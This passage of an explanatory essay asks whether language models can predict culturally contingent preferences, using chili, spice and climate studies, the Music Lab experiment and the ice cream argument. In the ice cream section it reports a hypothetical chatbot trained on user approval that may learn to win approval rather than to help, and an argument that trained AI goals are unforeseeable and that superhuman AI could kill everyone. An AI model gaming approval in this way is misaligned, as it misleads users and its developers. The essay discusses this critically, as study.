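# Can language models predict culturally contingent human preferences they were never told about?

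## The question and the terms needed to follow it

A culturally contingent preference is a like or dislike that differs between populations because of their histories, and that could have been different in the same surroundings. The taste for chili peppers is an example. Chilies contain capsaicin, a compound that causes a burning sensation. David Julius shared a Nobel Prize for using it to find a heat sensor in the skin's nerve endings (Nobel Assembly, *2021 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine*, 2021). Eating chili therefore triggers some of the same nerve responses as touching a hot object. Yet *Spicy Personality* (Uçuk and Spence, 2026), a review of research on spicy food, cites an estimate that about one person in four eats hot peppers every day.

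Suppose someone trained a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on text that covered the chemistry of capsaicin and the human habit of avoiding pain, but left out every passage about anyone enjoying chili. Could the model work out that billions of people seek the burn? It would be wrong to infer that people avoid chili because it hurts, or that they put up with the burn for the sake of the flavour. Scientific American's *On Capsaicin* reports that Frito-Lay tried to sell Mexicans chili-flavoured corn chips without capsaicin in the late 1970s, and the product flopped. The article also reports that experimenters could not train rats to prefer capsaicin, so evidence from other animals would be little help.

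Even if a model inferred that some people like chili, it would still have to predict which people do. Uçuk and Spence describe a comparison in which Thai consumers wanted spicy sensations more than Japanese consumers did and ate pungent food more often. They also give personality a large role, so culture explains only part of the variation.

Ordinary training text is full of recipes and restaurant reviews, so real models are not in this position. Researchers have to look for cases where the training text probably lacks the answer, and these are surprisingly hard to find.

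The question matters most for value learning, in which an AI system infers what people value from evidence such as what they say, choose or write, instead of having its developers write the values down by hand. The system should improve its guesses as it gets more evidence.

Contingent preferences are a hard test for this project because nobody can infer them from biology or general principles. Paul Rozin, the psychologist who studied how people come to like chili, explained in WGBH's *how do we grow to like the foods we once hated* (2015) that the signal going to the brain stays the same when aversion turns into liking. So a full description of the tongue and nerves would not distinguish a chili lover from the same person years earlier, when they hated it. The principle that people avoid pain is even less helpful, because it implies that people would avoid chili. The same difficulty is central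 to the argument over whether an outsider could have predicted ice cream.

One contributor to the online forum discussion *fragility of value vs llms* favours using a language model as a value learner's first guess at human values, which the learner would then improve. The quality of that guess depends partly on whether the model also supplies some preferences that people have not written down.

### Training a model and asking it for a prediction

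A language model is a large network of numerical settings, called weights. In pre-training, developers have the network predict what comes next in text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months of computing. Pre-training produces a base model, which continues whatever text a user gives it.

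Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that to continue a web forum thread plausibly, a model has to simulate the people in it, including their goals and ways of writing. By the same reasoning, to continue a restaurant review, a model needs some sense of what the reviewer enjoys. So one might expect a model to contain knowledge about tastes that no single sentence in its training data states. One reason for doubt is that pre-training rewards predicting what people write, and people write about their tastes selectively.

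Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through a second stage of training, called post-training. They train the model on example dialogues, reinforce the answers that human judges prefer and discourage the rest. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes this in its article on the *assistant axis* as choosing one character, the Assistant, from the many that the model learned to simulate. The "human preferences" used in this procedure are preferences between answers, not preferences about things like food.

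Researchers get predictions from either kind of model in two main ways, which *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) calls estimation and emulation. In estimation, they ask the model to estimate how a group would answer. For example, in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) told each model to imagine people from a named society rating how appropriate behaviors such as arguing at a party are. The model had to reply with only the average rating, on a scale from −2.5 to +2.5. In emulation, researchers have the model answer as a described person, such as a Protestant or a very conservative voter, and tally many such answers. Some studies mix the two. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) open some prompts with a line such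 as "You are from USA" and then ask for a percentage for each answer option.

The results depend heavily on whether a model is asked to estimate how people answered or to answer as the people described. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 questions about the economy that the Pew Research Center had put to Americans. One of their measures of error is the share of predicted answers that would have to move to a different option to match the survey. Splitting the answers evenly among the four options, which takes no knowledge, gives an error of 0.27. When asked for an estimate, the largest of the three post-trained models had an error of 0.19, and Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers added for comparison, had 0.14. When that same post-trained model was asked to answer as described people, its error rose to 0.43. The base version's error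 on this task was 0.27, the same as the even split, but on a second measure, which counts near misses as smaller errors, the base models nearly always beat the even split.

The post-trained models failed at emulation by giving nearly the same reply over and over and by making demographic groups differ about twice as much as the real groups do. The base models shrank those differences to about 70 per cent of their true size. *SimBench* (2025), a collection of tests of how well models simulate human behaviour, reports that base models came closer to the human answers on questions that divide people, as chili does, while post-trained models came closer on questions where people agree. If these results carry over from opinions to tastes, which neither study tested, a chatbot's poor performance as an imaginary chili eater would be weak evidence that the underlying model lacks the knowledge.

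### Predicting, sharing, respecting and approving

A cook who hates chili may know that tonight's guests love it. The cook then predicts the guests' preference without sharing it. Adding chili to the stew would respect the preference, even if the cook thinks chili ruins the palate, which is a judgement about whether the preference is a good one. Predicting a preference, sharing it, respecting it and judging it to be good are different things, and none of them implies any other, whether in cooks or in machines.

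With AI systems, people most often confuse predicting a preference with respecting it. A commenter in *fragility of value vs llms* gives the extreme example of a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Such a machine could know exactly what a person values and still not act on it. Predicting a preference is also different from sharing it. If a model correctly estimates how much Thais enjoy chili, its accuracy is no evidence that it has tastes of its own. Nor does a correct prediction show whether anyone should encourage the preference, since people enjoy many things they later regret.

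Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, measured something close to respect in action. They wrote scenes in which a person's wishes conflict with local custom, and had models choose which should prevail. In one scene, a guest at a meal in India is expected to wait for the host but would like to start while the food is hot. A Llama model and a GPT model often chose the guest's wishes. A Mistral model almost always chose custom, even when both people in the scene would rather have ignored it. Two models could have the same knowledge of Indian table manners and still differ in this way.

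### Preferences, norms and opinions

The guest at that meal has a preference, and the custom of waiting is a norm. A preference is what a person likes or would choose, and a norm is a shared judgement of what is acceptable. An opinion, as pollsters use the word, is a person's view on a public question, such as the questions about the economy in the Pew survey. With chili, enjoying the burn is a preference, the rule that a guest should not refuse the host's curry is a norm, and the view that shops should not sell extreme hot sauces to children is an opinion.

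The three can differ. People enjoy things their neighbours frown on, and they keep up customs they privately dislike. They also disagree about the norms. Borah and colleagues asked people in five countries to judge scenes and found the least agreement when participants judged situations in their own country. Models often matched the majority's choice, but they were poor at reproducing how people's answers divided, and the best correlation with human uncertainty was only 0.24.

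Most of the available prediction studies test norms or opinions, so they are only indirect evidence about tastes. It is hard to guess whether their results overstate or understate how well models predict tastes. Norms may be easier for a model to predict because people have to communicate them, as when parents correct children or travel writers warn visitors. Everyone in a village can share a taste without needing to mention it. Food might be the exception, because people write so much about what they eat.

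### Reading the numbers

An invented example illustrates most of the statistics. Suppose a survey measures how much people in four societies like chili, on a scale from 0 to 10, and finds averages of 2, 4, 6 and 8. Four predictors try to guess these averages.

| Predictor | Guesses | Correlation | Spread ratio | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average for every society | 5, 5, 5, 5 | undefined | 0 | 2 |
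| Right order, differences halved | 3.5, 4.5, 5.5, 6.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Right spread, neighbours swapped | 4, 2, 8, 6 | 0.6 | 1 | 2 |
| Two points too high everywhere | 4, 6, 8, 10 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The mean absolute error is the average distance between the guesses and the measured values, whether the guesses are too high or too low. Correlation measures how closely the guesses rise and fall with the measured values, on a scale from −1 to 1. A correlation of 1 means that they move together exactly, and 0 means that they have no such relation. A constant error doesn't affect the correlation, so the predictor that guesses two points too high everywhere still gets a 1. Pattern accuracy for a single item, such as liking for chili, is the correlation across societies for that item.

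The standard deviation describes how far values typically lie from their average, and it is about 2.2 for the four measured values. The spread ratio, which Eriksson and colleagues call compression, is the standard deviation of the guesses divided by that of the measured values. A ratio below 1 means the predictor makes societies look more alike than they are, as current models did for everyday norms in 90 societies.

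No single figure is enough to judge a predictor. Three of the four predictors have the same mean absolute error, 2, but they get different things right. The one that swaps neighbours has information about where people like chili, yet its error is no lower than that of guessing the overall average. The measured values are also imperfect, because a survey reaches only some of the people in a society. Eriksson and colleagues calculate that even a predictor with the true averages would correlate at only about 0.90 with their survey.

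A baseline is a simple rule, such as guessing the overall average, that a predictor must beat before its score counts as evidence of knowledge. A weak baseline makes a model look better than it is. In *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026), a model wrote a description of each survey respondent from some of that person's answers, then predicted the person's other answers. On the Pew surveys in the study, the predictions were right about 65 to 70 per cent of the time, against 14 to 20 per cent for random guessing among five or seven options. Random guessing is a weak baseline, because always picking the most popular answer would also beat it on any question where most people agree.

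The study is also an example of out-of-sample prediction, which means predicting cases that were not in the data the predictor learned from. How much such a test proves depends on how different the new cases are from the old ones. Further answers from the same people to the same survey are only slightly different. Answers from other people, societies or periods are more different, and success on similar cases does not guarantee success on these.

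Lee and colleagues ran into this problem when they built descriptions of people from film reviews and shopping histories and used them to predict opinions in American surveys. On the General Social Survey, a model that received only the question had an error of 0.169, measured as the share of misplaced answers. Adding one fact about the group, such as "You are Male", reduced the error to 0.151. With the descriptions from film reviews, the error was 0.169, the same as with the question alone. Lee and colleagues attributed much of the failure to a mismatch between the people who wrote the reviews and the people in the surveys.

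The imaginary chili test is an even more extreme case. The model would have no reports of anyone in any society enjoying chili, so it would have to reason from other pleasures that start out unpleasant, such as frightening rides and films that make people cry.

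## What makes a preference culturally contingent

Chili is an easy example, but harder cases need a stricter definition. A preference is culturally contingent if populations differ in it because people picked it up from those around them, who had picked it up from others. It must also be possible that a population with the same bodies and surroundings could have ended up without it.

The last condition is the hardest to check because it concerns something that never happened. Researchers can compare groups that live in similar surroundings but have different histories, and groups that share a history but live in different surroundings. If the preference differs in the first comparison and is the same in the second, it is probably contingent. Clean comparisons are rare because neighbouring peoples usually share both a climate and much of their history.

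A liking for sweet things is innate and shared by babies everywhere, so it isn't culturally contingent. One person's fondness for cold pizza at breakfast isn't either, because it doesn't distinguish one population from another. Such quirks can be as arbitrary as any custom. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) even argues that a single person can have conventions, which help their past and future selves coordinate. Always leaving the keys in the same bowl would be an example. But a quirk becomes a culturally contingent preference only if other people copy it and pass it on.

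Some preferences differ between populations because the thing preferred is useful in one place and useless in another. People in cold countries like thick coats, and anyone who moved there would soon like them too. A liking for milk is harder to classify because many adults cannot digest it comfortably, and the ability to do so depends on genes that spread among peoples who kept dairy animals. History is part of the explanation, but these populations now differ in their bodies as well as their upbringing, so a difference in how much they like milk need not be cultural.

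A pure convention, such as driving on the right, is arbitrary but is not a taste, because drivers don't prefer the right side for its own sake. If everyone else switched to the left, a sensible driver would want to switch too, whereas a chili lover who settles among people who eat plain food still wants chili.

### Conventions and degrees of arbitrariness

Philosophers have studied arbitrariness most closely in conventions. David Lewis published the standard account in 1969. He began with coordination problems, in which people gain by fitting their actions together and can do so in more than one way. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road. Each gets a payoff of 1 if both keep right or both keep left, and 0 if they choose different sides. Neither side is better, but once most people keep right, nobody gains by keeping left.

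Lewis defines a convention as a regularity in how a population behaves in a recurring situation, subject to conditions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out. Everyone conforms to the regularity and expects everyone else to. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions, and wants everyone to conform if at least all but one do. There is also an alternative regularity, incompatible with the first, that everyone would want everyone to follow if at least all but one did. All of this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

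A convention is arbitrary because an alternative to it exists. Tyler Burge accepted this but denied that people have to know about the alternative. He imagined an isolated society whose members believe, as a matter of religion, that theirs is the only possible language. Their language is still conventional, because it arose by historical accident rather than by any biological, psychological or sociological law, and with similar effort they could have learned another that would have served them about as well. Burge's version suits tastes better than Lewis's, because people who find a food delicious seldom think of it as one of several they might have come to like.

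Lewis's account fits tastes badly in another way. Wayne Davis objected that fashions solve no coordination problem, since people do not usually care how others dress. Much the same is true of food, since one diner's enjoyment of a curry does not depend on what other diners order. Coordination therefore does not explain why people across a country enjoy the same dishes, though it can explain why they all drive on the same side of the road.

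Arbitrariness also comes in degrees, and O'Connor (2020) proposed a way to measure it in *Measuring Conventionality*. For example, a population might choose between customs A and B, where two people who both follow A get 1 each, two who both follow B get 50 each, and a mismatched pair gets nothing. People copy whoever is doing well. If a share p of the population follows A, an A-follower gets p on average and a B-follower gets 50 × (1 − p), so A spreads only if p is greater than 50/51, or about 98 per cent. If every starting point is equally likely, the population ends up with B about 98 times in 100, which makes B only slightly arbitrary.

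O'Connor's measure is entropy, the average amount an observer learns from seeing the outcome. To calculate it, one multiplies the probability p of each outcome by −log₂ p and adds the results. The choice of which side of the road to drive on has two equally likely outcomes, so its entropy is 1 bit. The lopsided choice between A and B has an entropy of about 0.14 bits, and a choice among a thousand equally likely words for a fork would have about 10. By this measure, most customs are partly useful and partly arbitrary.

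O'Connor acknowledges that the result depends on how one describes the outcomes. If the possible outcomes for a cuisine are "spicy" and "mild", there is at most 1 bit of uncertainty. If the possible outcomes are all the dishes that people might have invented, there is far more. So a predictor might do well at predicting whether a people likes spicy food but be unable to name its favourite stew.

### How punishment can keep almost any rule in place

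An arbitrary practice can last if people punish those who depart from it. *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) models this mathematically. In the model, people with a "moralistic" strategy follow a rule, punish anyone who breaks it, and also punish anyone who fails to punish. This strategy is stable once it is common, provided the punishment is severe enough. The rule does not have to benefit anyone, which is why the title includes "or anything else".

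Suppose following a rule against eating a nutritious fish lowers a person's payoff by 1, and being punished for breaking it lowers that payoff by 5. People then do better by following the rule. Punishing a rule-breaker lowers the punisher's payoff by 2, but refusing to punish lowers it by 5, because others punish the refusal. A newcomer therefore does best by avoiding the fish and helping to enforce the rule. The same reasoning applies to a rule against eating a poisonous fish or wearing a blue hat. When almost everyone complies, people rarely have to punish anyone, so enforcement lowers their payoffs very little.

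It is harder to explain how the punishing starts. Henrich and Boyd (2001) note that people who punish benefit the whole group at a loss to themselves, so those who comply but leave the punishing to others do better. Punishing people who don't punish leaves the same problem, because someone must then punish those who fail to do that. The 1992 result therefore explains why arbitrary rules persist better than it explains where they come from.

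People enforce harmful rules in laboratory experiments. In a standard public goods game, players pay into a common pot, and the payments benefit the group. In *Peer Punishment Promotes Enforcement of Bad Social Norms* (2017), Abbink and colleagues changed the returns so that every payment left both the payer and the group worse off. Players paid in more when they could punish one another, and the group lost money as a result. In a second experiment, most participants judged it socially inappropriate not to pay, although not paying was best for everyone.

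These results are about norms, not preferences. Someone who avoids the forbidden fish for fear that the neighbours will punish them may still want to eat it. But their grandchildren may never taste it and so never get the chance to like it. Punishment could shape tastes indirectly in this way, but neither the model nor the experiment tested that.

### Eight histories for the same 48 songs

Nobody can rerun the history of Mexico to see whether its people would come to like chili again, but Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran a similar experiment on a small scale in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They built a website called Music Lab, where people could listen to songs, rate them and download them for free, and ran several copies of this market side by side.

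The researchers needed songs that nobody knew, so they drew about 200 bands at random from a music site and removed those that had toured widely or attracted many visitors. They ended up with 48 songs by 48 bands, and neither a student radio DJ nor a music editor recognised any of them. The 14,341 participants came mostly from a website for teenagers, and about four in five lived in the United States.

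The site assigned each visitor at random to one of nine groups. One group, with a fifth of the visitors, saw only the names of the bands and songs. Its members chose independently, so Salganik and colleagues used a song's share of this group's downloads to measure its quality, meaning its appeal to this audience without social influence. Visitors in the other eight groups, which the researchers called worlds, also saw how many earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads. The researchers ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people per world. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. The second time, visitors to the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, which made popularity much harder to ignore.

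In all eight worlds, the popular songs were more popular and the unpopular ones less popular than in the independent group. More importantly for path dependence, which songs became hits varied between worlds. To measure this variation, the researchers averaged the differences in each song's share of downloads between every pair of worlds. With only 700 people in a world, some variation would arise by chance, so they also split the independent group in half at random 1,000 times and compared the halves. The worlds differed from one another more than the halves did, and they differed more in the second experiment, when the songs appeared in order of popularity.

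Quality still mattered, in that the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, showed visitors an inverted popularity ranking. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, though the very best songs eventually recovered.

The experiment is direct evidence of path dependence in what people choose, but weaker evidence about what they enjoy. Download counts may have steered visitors towards certain songs without changing how much they liked what they heard. Downloads did reflect liking to some extent, because a song's rating had a correlation of 0.87 with the chance that a listener would download it. The comparison between the two experiments is also imperfect, because 36 per cent of participants were female in the first and 74 per cent in the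 second. Salganik and colleagues doubted that this made much difference. They also expected social influence to be far stronger outside the laboratory, where people share opinions and companies advertise.

### The dispute over spice and climate

Food tends to be spicier in hot countries than in cold ones. If heat makes spices useful, a taste for them might be a sensible response to climate, with much less room for historical accident. Billing and Sherman (1998) argued for this in *Antimicrobial Functions of Spices*. Many spices contain compounds that kill bacteria or slow their growth, and meat spoils faster in the heat. Billing and Sherman accepted that people use spices because they taste good, but argued that people came to like the taste because those who enjoyed it had less food poisoning, lived longer and had more children.

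To test this, they counted the spices in 4,578 meat recipes from 93 traditional cookbooks, covering 36 countries and 43 spices. This measures how people cook, which only indirectly indicates what they like. In ten countries, including India, Ethiopia and Thailand, every recipe contained at least one spice. In Norway and Finland, about a third contained none. Across the 34 countries for which they had no separate regional cookbooks, average temperature correlated at 0.57 with the number of spices per recipe and at 0.76 with the share of recipes that used chilies. Rainfall had no significant relation to spice use.

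Other findings also fitted the hypothesis. All 30 spices tested in laboratories inhibited at least some bacteria, and garlic, onion, allspice and oregano inhibited every species tested. Cooks in hot countries used more of the strongest antibacterial spices, but use of the weaker ones was not significantly related to temperature. Local availability did not explain the pattern, because hot countries had no more kinds of spice plant than cold ones. People there used a larger fraction of the kinds they had.

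The weakness was treating the 36 countries as independent evidence. Norway, Sweden and Denmark are all cold and have fairly plain traditional food, but they also share much of their heritage. If their cooks inherited or borrowed the same habits, the three countries are closer to one observation than to three. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. Billing and Sherman tried to avoid it by keeping only countries from unrelated groups, but this left too few to analyse. So they kept all 36, warned that some were more independent than others, and cited the view that the problem is more likely to hide real patterns than to create false ones.

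Bromham, Skeels and colleagues (2021), in *There is little evidence that spicy food in hot countries is an adaptation*, returned to the question with 33,750 recipes from 70 cuisines, which used 93 spices between them. They borrowed methods from evolutionary biology, where related species raise the same difficulty. These methods estimate how similar two cuisines should be, given how close together and how closely related they are, and then test whether temperature helps explain the use of spices. Hotter places had spicier food, but temperature explained nothing beyond the expected resemblance between neighbouring and related cuisines.

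Because temperature was only a stand-in for the risk of infection, *Why do hot countries have spicy food?* also tested that risk directly. Cuisines with more spices come from places with more foodborne illness, but those places also have more disease spread by mosquitoes and more fatal car accidents, which spices would not prevent. National income per person and life expectancy predicted spice use better than temperature or infection did. Vinegar and alcohol also act against microbes, yet cooks did not use them more where infection was more common. Meat dishes contained more spices, but they contained more ingredients of every kind.

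Some cuisines also fit the climate explanation poorly. Big Think's *Warmer climate, spicier food. But which country is the spiciest?* reports that Ethiopia was the spiciest in the 2021 data, although it is slightly cooler than other spicy regions. Ghana is hot but uses about as few spices as the United Kingdom. Cuisines in mainland East Asia average two to four spices per recipe in both cold and hot regions, as one would expect if cooking followed shared history more than climate. However, Billing and Sherman had found that spice use rose with temperature within countries as well as between them.

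The re-analysis removes the main support for the antimicrobial hypothesis without disproving it. The number of spices in a recipe is a poor measure of the dose, and a large handful of chilies might inhibit bacteria more than a pinch each of six other spices. The failure of one environmental explanation also doesn't prove that the differences are historical accidents. Bromham and colleagues found that spice use is associated with health and poverty, and nobody has established why. Spice use is probably contingent to a considerable degree, but how much is still unknown.

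### Does contingent mean unpredictable?

It is tempting to conclude that nobody could predict a contingent preference without being told about it. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. A culturally contingent preference could have turned out differently in the same surroundings.
2. So nobody can derive it from the surroundings and human biology.
3. If nobody can derive a preference from those, nobody can predict it.
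4. So nobody can predict a culturally contingent preference.

The starting point is true by definition, but the claim that nobody can derive the preference from surroundings and biology is true only if deriving it requires certainty. In O'Connor's lopsided example, history could have produced custom A, but a bet on B would win about 98 times in 100.

A predictor can use the customs of neighbouring and related cultures as well as surroundings and biology, because customs spread between neighbours and pass from parents to children. Someone who knows that the Dutch word for a fork is *vork* has a good chance of guessing the English one, although no fact about forks would suggest it. The distances and family relationships between cuisines account for more than half of the variation in how many spices cooks use. Neighbouring cuisines are as good a guide to spice use as temperature is.

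A people's other customs also help predict their preferences. Frito-Lay sold chips in Mexico that tasted of chili but did not burn, and they failed. A visitor who had seen Mexicans put chili on fruit and sweets might have predicted this. These clues do not have to cause the preference to be useful. Hotter countries tend to have spicier food, so someone who knew only that a country was hot should guess that its food was spicier than average, even if Bromham and colleagues are right that heat does not make people add spices.

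The argument works best against a predictor that knows physics, chemistry and biology but nothing about other human societies. A language model that has read about a people's neighbours, ancestors and other habits is much better placed to predict that people's preferences. The average of neighbouring countries is therefore a demanding baseline. If a model predicts a country's spice use no better than that average does, it may have learned only that neighbours are alike.

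### What even an ideal predictor would miss

Clues from relatives and neighbours are useful only where a custom has left traces outside the group in question. Music Lab offered no such clues. A predictor might have known all 48 songs perfectly, along with the tastes of everyone who might visit the site, but not who would arrive first in each world. It would have had to make the same forecast for all eight worlds, because they had the same songs, the same starting point and randomly assigned visitors. Yet the worlds turned out differently. Salganik and colleagues conclude that more knowledge of the songs or the participants could not remove this kind of uncertainty.

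The ideal predictor could predict that the best songs would probably do well and that the worst would not become hits, and it could assign probabilities to the songs in between. After seeing the early downloads in one world, it could improve its forecast for that world. But it could not identify beforehand which middling song would become popular by chance.

The same reasoning limits how well a language model can be expected to predict customs. If two customs were equally likely to arise and the choice left no trace in anything the model has read, no model can be expected to score above 50 per cent over many such cases. A score of 50 per cent would therefore not be evidence that the model is ignorant of human nature. If a model scored 95 per cent, the answers were almost certainly somewhere in the text it had read. Nobody knows exactly what the limit is for real customs, because each society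 has had only one history.

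## Could an outsider have predicted ice cream?

Ice cream is popular in so many countries that its success looks less like an accident than a Music Lab hit does. Its success is still partly contingent, because frozen sweetened cream is an invention that people had to learn from one another. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use ice cream as an example of a preference that an outsider could not have foreseen. The example supports one step of the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

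Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who know exactly how evolution shaped the human sense of taste. The aliens could work out that people would like fat, sugar and salt, and might predict that future humans would enjoy raw bear fat covered with honey and sprinkled with salt flakes. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the aliens would not predict ice cream.

### What the argument is about

The argument has two premises about people, two about AI, and a conclusion:

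1. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate nutritious food, but it did so by making certain tastes pleasant, not by giving people a desire for nutrition.
2. An outsider who knew this could predict the general kind of food that people would like, but not the particular foods they would invent and enjoy once they had better technology.
3. Training shapes an AI in a similarly indirect way, by strengthening whatever produces good results during training.
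4. A powerful AI will have many options that it did not have during training, just as people now have foods that their ancestors did not.
5. So even developers who know in detail how they trained an AI cannot foresee what it will want once it is powerful.

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to the book, defends the first premise by pointing out that our ancestors had to eat long before they could understand nutrition. Genes that linked sweetness to pleasure were a much simpler solution than genes for a concept of healthy food. Squirrels similarly hoard nuts by instinct, probably without knowing that winter is coming. People are clearly unlike the creatures in Yudkowsky's older essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, who care only about spreading their genes and give up candy as soon as it reduces their chances of doing so.

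The second premise depends on details that seem to have little to do with nutrition. Honey is about 82 per cent sugar and animal fat is almost pure fat, so an even mixture has roughly twice as much sugar as ice cream and five times as much fat. Aliens who assumed that more is better would therefore predict that people prefer bear fat with honey. They would also have to explain why people like ice cream frozen but not melted, which *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* mentions. Sucralose, an artificial sweetener, is an even stranger case. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* explains that selection for eating energy-rich food produced a liking for sweetness, and people then found something sweet that provides no energy.

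The supplement illustrates the premise about training with a chatbot whose developers reward it when users approve of its answers. The rewards fit two goals, helping people and getting people to say it helped. The developers may not find out which goal the chatbot has learned until the two conflict.

The conclusion is about what AI systems will want. The book's chapter on the subject is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For", and its online resources include the question "What will AIs want?" In the analogy, humans stand for the AI and the aliens stand for its developers. A language model that predicts human tastes is in the aliens' position, but with far more information. Yudkowsky and Soares could therefore be right that nobody can foresee the goals of a future AI, even if today's models can predict well what people like to eat.

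### Someone makes the bear fat dish

The example assumes that bear fat with honey and salt is a poor guess. A blogger tested this in November 2025 and described the result in *I ate bear fat, to prove a point* (2025). The blogger bought a jar of bear fat from a company in Vermont, added local honey and flaky salt, and served it with bread and crackers at Inkhaven, a gathering of bloggers. To avoid parasites, the blogger replaced the raw fat in the original example with rendered fat, which has been melted and purified.

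The blogger gave the bear fat 6 or 7 out of 10 and had some more. About ten people came to try it, and six filled in a survey rating both it and ice cream. Three preferred ice cream, two preferred the bear fat, and one gave both a 10. None of the six gave the bear fat less than 7, and both foods averaged 8.5.

The survey measured a preference, but it is weak evidence about people in general. The blogger gave several reasons for doubt in the comments on *And it was surprisingly good*, the version of the post on the forum LessWrong. Only people who wanted to try bear fat took part, and some may have enjoyed the novelty. They compared a carefully prepared snack in front of them with ice cream from memory, and may have been remembering ordinary ice cream. Yudkowsky replied that the snack was not popular in supermarkets, and guessed that some of his admirers had exaggerated how good it was because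 they were so keen to prove him wrong. The blogger thought that those who liked it most were sincere, because they went back for more.

Even this small test makes it implausible that people would find the dish disgusting. But people can enjoy a food without preferring it to ice cream, and they can prefer it without any company finding a way to sell it. For this reason, the blogger accepted that the argument still had some merit. Aliens who correctly predicted that people would enjoy bear fat if they tried it would not know which foods people mass-produce.

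### Farming, digestion and hindsight

One LessWrong commenter doubted that ice cream was so hard to predict. People mass-produce foods that are easy to mass-produce, and bears are hard to farm. Aliens who thought about this for five minutes would choose domesticated plant-eaters over bears, cream over body fat, and plant sugar over honey. The commenter also argued that a meal of pure fat makes people feel sick, whereas cream is easier to digest because its fat is already dispersed in water. Raw bear meat also carries parasites, so it makes sense for people to find raw meat disgusting unless they have learned to trust it, as Germans trust the raw pork they eat on bread.

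These points show that the aliens' guess was careless. A better-informed alien would have cooked the fat, as the blogger did. But ease of farming cannot fully explain ice cream's success, because pigs are easy to farm and lard with honey and salt is not a popular supermarket treat either.

Defending the argument by saying that bears are hard to farm also has a problem, because Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with what a mind chooses when it has more options. If people liked bear fat best and ate ice cream only because bears are hard to farm, better technology would bring them closer to what the aliens predicted. The defence works only if most people would choose ice cream when offered both. That is quite likely, but the survey cannot settle it.

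Another commenter objected that explaining ice cream after the fact is much easier than predicting something new. The aliens might need to know about the chemistry of living things, the roles of different animals, how mammals feed their young, and how parasites and nervous systems work. A third asked whether the critic could predict another feature of the evolved world that they did not already know about. The critic replied that aliens who had travelled that far would surely have noticed domestication and run experiments, but admitted thinking of the digestion explanation only after eating pure oils.

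The same critic unintentionally illustrated the problem. The critic asked why people do not salt ice cream and immediately answered that the salt would melt it. But people do salt ice cream, and salted caramel is a common flavour. If someone can explain a supposed fact that is false, their ability to explain a true one is little evidence that they could have predicted it.

### How detailed does a prediction have to be?

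The economist Robin Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, objected that the book's argument should apply to our descendants as well as to AI, because selection and culture will change them too. If how a mind came about lets us predict so little of what it will want, we would have to expect our descendants to value nothing worthwhile and to kill anyone weaker than themselves. Hanson also thought that past selection or training probably allows some predictions.

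A reply below Hanson's original post compared unguided change to random changes to an engine's blueprint. Random changes would ruin the engine, but a competent engineer's changes might not. Similarly, people who value joy can deliberately raise others who value it. This is a reasonable answer to the point about descendants, but it does not address Hanson's doubt about prediction. The ice cream example partly supports that doubt, because the aliens correctly predict a liking for fat, sugar and salt.

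When readers of another forum discussed Hanson's post in January 2026, Falk Lieder argued that ice cream, sucralose and contraception were all predictable because any creature with limited abilities needs a way to detect when it has achieved something useful, such as finding energy. Such a detector checks only a few features, so something new that shares them will set it off. Erich Grunewald replied that the theory may predict that such misfires will happen, but not which ones. The theory seems even less helpful with poetry, chess or monasticism, whose connection to any simple detector is much more complicated.

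Lieder and Grunewald can both be right, because they have different levels of detail in mind. An alien who knew how taste receptors work might predict that people would one day find a sweet substance without calories. To predict sucralose in particular, the alien would need to know which molecules chemists would happen to make and taste.

Adding detail to a prediction can never make it more probable. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the aliens are 95 per cent sure people will like sweet, fatty foods. If people do, the aliens think there is a 40 per cent chance that a favourite treat will be sweetened cream, and if it is, a 25 per cent chance that people will freeze it. The probability of frozen sweetened cream is then 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.25, or about 10 per cent. That is low, but if there were a thousand equally specific treats to choose from, it would be about a hundred times better than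 a random guess, which would have a 0.1 per cent chance of being right.

The form of the question matters for the same reason. Aliens asked whether people would prefer ice cream, raw liver or boiled oats as a treat would probably answer correctly. With the same knowledge of people, they would probably fail to name ice cream if they were given no options. A claim that someone can or cannot predict a preference therefore means little unless we know how detailed the answer has to be and what the alternatives are.

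### Predicting from origins and from related preferences

The aliens have to predict a taste from the causes that produced it, such as natural selection and the foods available to early humans. A language model can also predict a taste from related preferences, using a large record of what the same people like and dislike. Removing every mention of ice cream from its training text would still leave passages about custard, whipped cream, fruit ices and cold drinks on hot days.

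The difference becomes clearer if the aliens get more information one step at a time. Nobody has run this as an experiment, and hindsight makes the later guesses look easier than they would be, but the progress might go roughly like this:

| Information added | Reasonable best guess | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| How selection shaped taste, and what early humans ate | Something fatty, sweet and salty, such as bear fat with honey | Nearly everything about the actual food |
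| How digestion, disease and taste receptors work | Cooked fat, or fat mixed with water; perhaps a sweetener without energy | Which fat and which sweetener |
| Which plants and animals people can farm | Sweetened milk or cream | Whether people have it hot, cold or frozen |
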